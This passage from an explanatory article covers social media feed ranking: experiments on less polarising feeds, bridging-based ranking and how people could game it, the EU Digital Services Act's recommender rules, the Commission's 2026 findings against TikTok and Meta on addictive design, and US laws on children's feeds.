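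People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups with added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers suggest that bad news upset people, or that the added posts displaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. A platform may therefore have to choose between a less polarising feed and one that people like more, even if neither reduces engagement much.

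### Creators had no reason to respond

Stray and colleagues suspect that their results show the long-term effect, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. They may be right about the users in the experiment, but the results cannot show the long-term effect on creators, however long the experiment lasted.

About 6,700 people had a changed feed. Even if all of them followed a politician with a million followers, they would be less than 1% of her audience, so she would gain almost nothing by writing more politely. The new rankings could therefore only use posts that people had written for the old ones.

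The researchers expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. Less polarised users might also share less polarising content. Both effects are plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the ranking software scores as constructive, for example by putting an attack inside a compassionate personal story. The outcome depends largely on whether imitation takes less effort than real improvement, as in the model of quality and clickbait.

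A test of how creators respond might not need to be long. American newspapers changed how they wrote Facebook posts within three weeks of the company's 2022 announcement about political content. The test could follow the design of the short-video experiment, which matched a group of users with a group of creators. But a platform would have to run it, because researchers with a browser extension cannot change what most of a creator's audience sees.

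### Rewarding approval from both sides

The Diverse Approval method is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to groups that usually disagree. Twitter used a related idea in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, which adds a user's note to a misleading post if people who tend to disagree with each other rate the note helpful.

Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing readers see four posts. An engagement ranking might score each post by its total likes, while a bridging ranking might score it by the number of likes from whichever side liked it less.

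| Post | Likes from the left | Likes from the right | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the left | 5 | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| Attack on the right | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Plan for flood defences | 40 | 35 | 75 | 35 |
| False rumour about a foreign company | 45 | 50 | 95 | 45 |

Ranking by total likes puts both attacks above the flood plan, while the bridging rule puts them well below it. Under the bridging rule, a party that wants reach would have less reason to attack its rivals. But the false rumour comes first under both rules. Bridging rewards agreement, and people on both sides can agree on something false or dislike the same outsiders.

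Authors and their supporters could also game the rule in several ways:

- **Fake accounts.** The attack on the right needs 31 more likes from the right to pass the flood plan. Fake accounts that look left-wing would not help, so its supporters would need 31 that pass as right-wing. They could prepare these by liking right-wing posts first, which takes more effort than simply adding likes.
- **Boycotts.** If 31 right-wing readers withhold their likes from the flood plan because a left-wing mayor proposed it, its score drops from 35 to 4, below both attacks. The rule therefore gives an organised group on either side a veto.
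- **Writing for the judge.** In the experiment, a language model predicted which posts both parties would value, so fake likes would not have directly changed its verdict. Authors could instead try different wordings on a similar model until one scored well, much as web authors do with search engines.

These forms of gaming are hypothetical, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to try them. Even without gaming, the evidence for Diverse Approval is weak. It did not significantly reduce polarisation on its own, and it was the only method that significantly reduced time spent on X. Pleasant but empty posts could easily win approval from both sides, so the researchers replaced political and social posts only with other posts about political or social issues.

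### What the Digital Services Act requires

A company that profits from engagement may not change its ranking voluntarily, as when Facebook's management declined to extend the fixes. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to regulate such systems. The EU adopted it in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024 (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). Three of its requirements directly affect recommenders.

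Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms of service the main criteria their recommenders use, why those criteria matter, and how users can change them. These explanations affect what people believe about the ranking. In the music-player experiment, such beliefs changed how often people pressed "like", so a clear explanation might help users steer their feeds. Creators might also use it to game the ranking. A general list of criteria without weights would probably not help either group much.

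Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Choosing this version cuts the link between what people do and what the system shows them next.

Letting users choose a feed without profiling does less to change what creators write. If one user in ten chooses it, creators still reach the other nine through the old ranking. A platform could also rank this feed by overall popularity instead of chronologically, which involves no profiling but still rewards engagement. If the feed is chronological, creators can gain reach by posting more often. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X give little reason to expect that switching to a chronological feed will quickly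 change people's political attitudes.

Articles 34 and 35 require the same large companies to assess each year whether their services, including their recommenders, create "systemic" risks, for example to public health, children or elections. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender. This is the part of the law that could change a target metric for everyone, but the company proposes how.

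Independent auditors check whether companies comply with the Digital Services Act. The risk reports measure performance against the risks that the law describes. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. A company can therefore produce a thorough assessment while the feedback loop continues unchanged.

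### Where the cases on addictive design stand

The European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, began challenging the design of recommenders in 2026. Isola notes that "addictive design" has no precise definition. She describes it as a combination of features, user data and algorithms that a company uses to keep people on a service for as long as possible. Part of the attraction is that users don't know whether the next video will be rewarding, as with the next pull of a slot machine.

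By early December 2026 the Commission had published three sets of preliminary findings on this subject.

| Date in 2026 | Service | What the Commission objected to | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Similar features, including personalised recommendations | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll |
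| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of repeated videos on subjects such as sadness and body image | Give more weight to stated preferences and stop using viewing time to recommend videos |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises TikTok's existing screen-time tools as easy to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* describes the preliminary finding as the first time the Commission had taken a legal position on the design features of a social media company.

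These findings are preliminary, and a company can contest them before the Commission decides, although Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, describes the July findings as "ordering" Meta to disable features. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and also rejects those from November (Holt, 2026, *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*). Meta has since promised to simplify how users report illegal content, which will close a different case, but the addictive-design case against it continues (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

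Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025, its maximum fine would be about $11 billion. But the Commission's first DSA fine, against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than ranking. No platform has yet changed its ranking under a final DSA decision on addictive design, so there is no before-and-after evidence of the effect of such a decision.

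### What the proposed changes would do to the loop

Removing infinite scroll and adding breaks would mainly reduce how many videos people watch. In the DeepMind model, it takes roughly 490 showings to turn a mild interest into a strong one. That would take about ten days at 50 showings a day, or about 20 days if breaks halved the daily number. The interest would still become just as strong unless it faded between sessions, which the model does not include. Breaks may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as sleep, but they do not change what the recommender rewards.

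The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission also found that TikTok prioritises viewing time over users' requests to see less of something.

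Predicted viewing time can outweigh a user's request to see less of something. Suppose a feed gives a video one point for each second a user is predicted to watch, and subtracts 10 points if she has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. She usually watches weight-loss videos for 40 seconds and cooking videos for 15. After she presses the button on a weight-loss video, weight-loss videos still score 30 and cooking videos 15, so the feed keeps showing her weight-loss videos. If viewing time didn't count, weight-loss videos would score −10 and cooking videos 0, so the feed would rank cooking videos higher.

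Viewing time is also the signal people find hardest to control. In Shirali's model, it reflects users' impulses rather than their deliberate choices, so ranking without it could make the feed much easier for them to steer.

The effect on creators depends on which ranking signals replace the current ones. If TikTok gave more weight to comments and shares, creators might turn to provocation, as some publishers probably did after Facebook made a similar change in 2018. The Commission wants users' explicit preferences to count for more, which avoids part of this problem. But someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos, and a feed that followed her stated preferences would show them to her. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. Those tests would be more informative if they covered what creators produce as well as what users see.

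### American rules on feeds for children

Most American cases against social media companies concern compensation or harm to children rather than the ranking itself. TechCentral.ie reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit in which most US states accused it of deliberately designing addictive features. The payment makes the old design more expensive, but it changes the loop only if Meta changes what it optimises.

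Two state laws from 2024, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, generally prohibit platforms from using data about minors to choose or rank what appears in their feeds unless a parent consents. Platforms have challenged California's rules in court, and Holt mentions a lawsuit over the state's restrictions on "addictive features" for users under 16.

Like the EU's option of a feed without profiling, these laws cut the link between a user's behaviour and their own recommendations, but they make this the default for children. Children would still see posts from the accounts they follow, and most creators also write for adults, whose feeds can continue to reward engagement.
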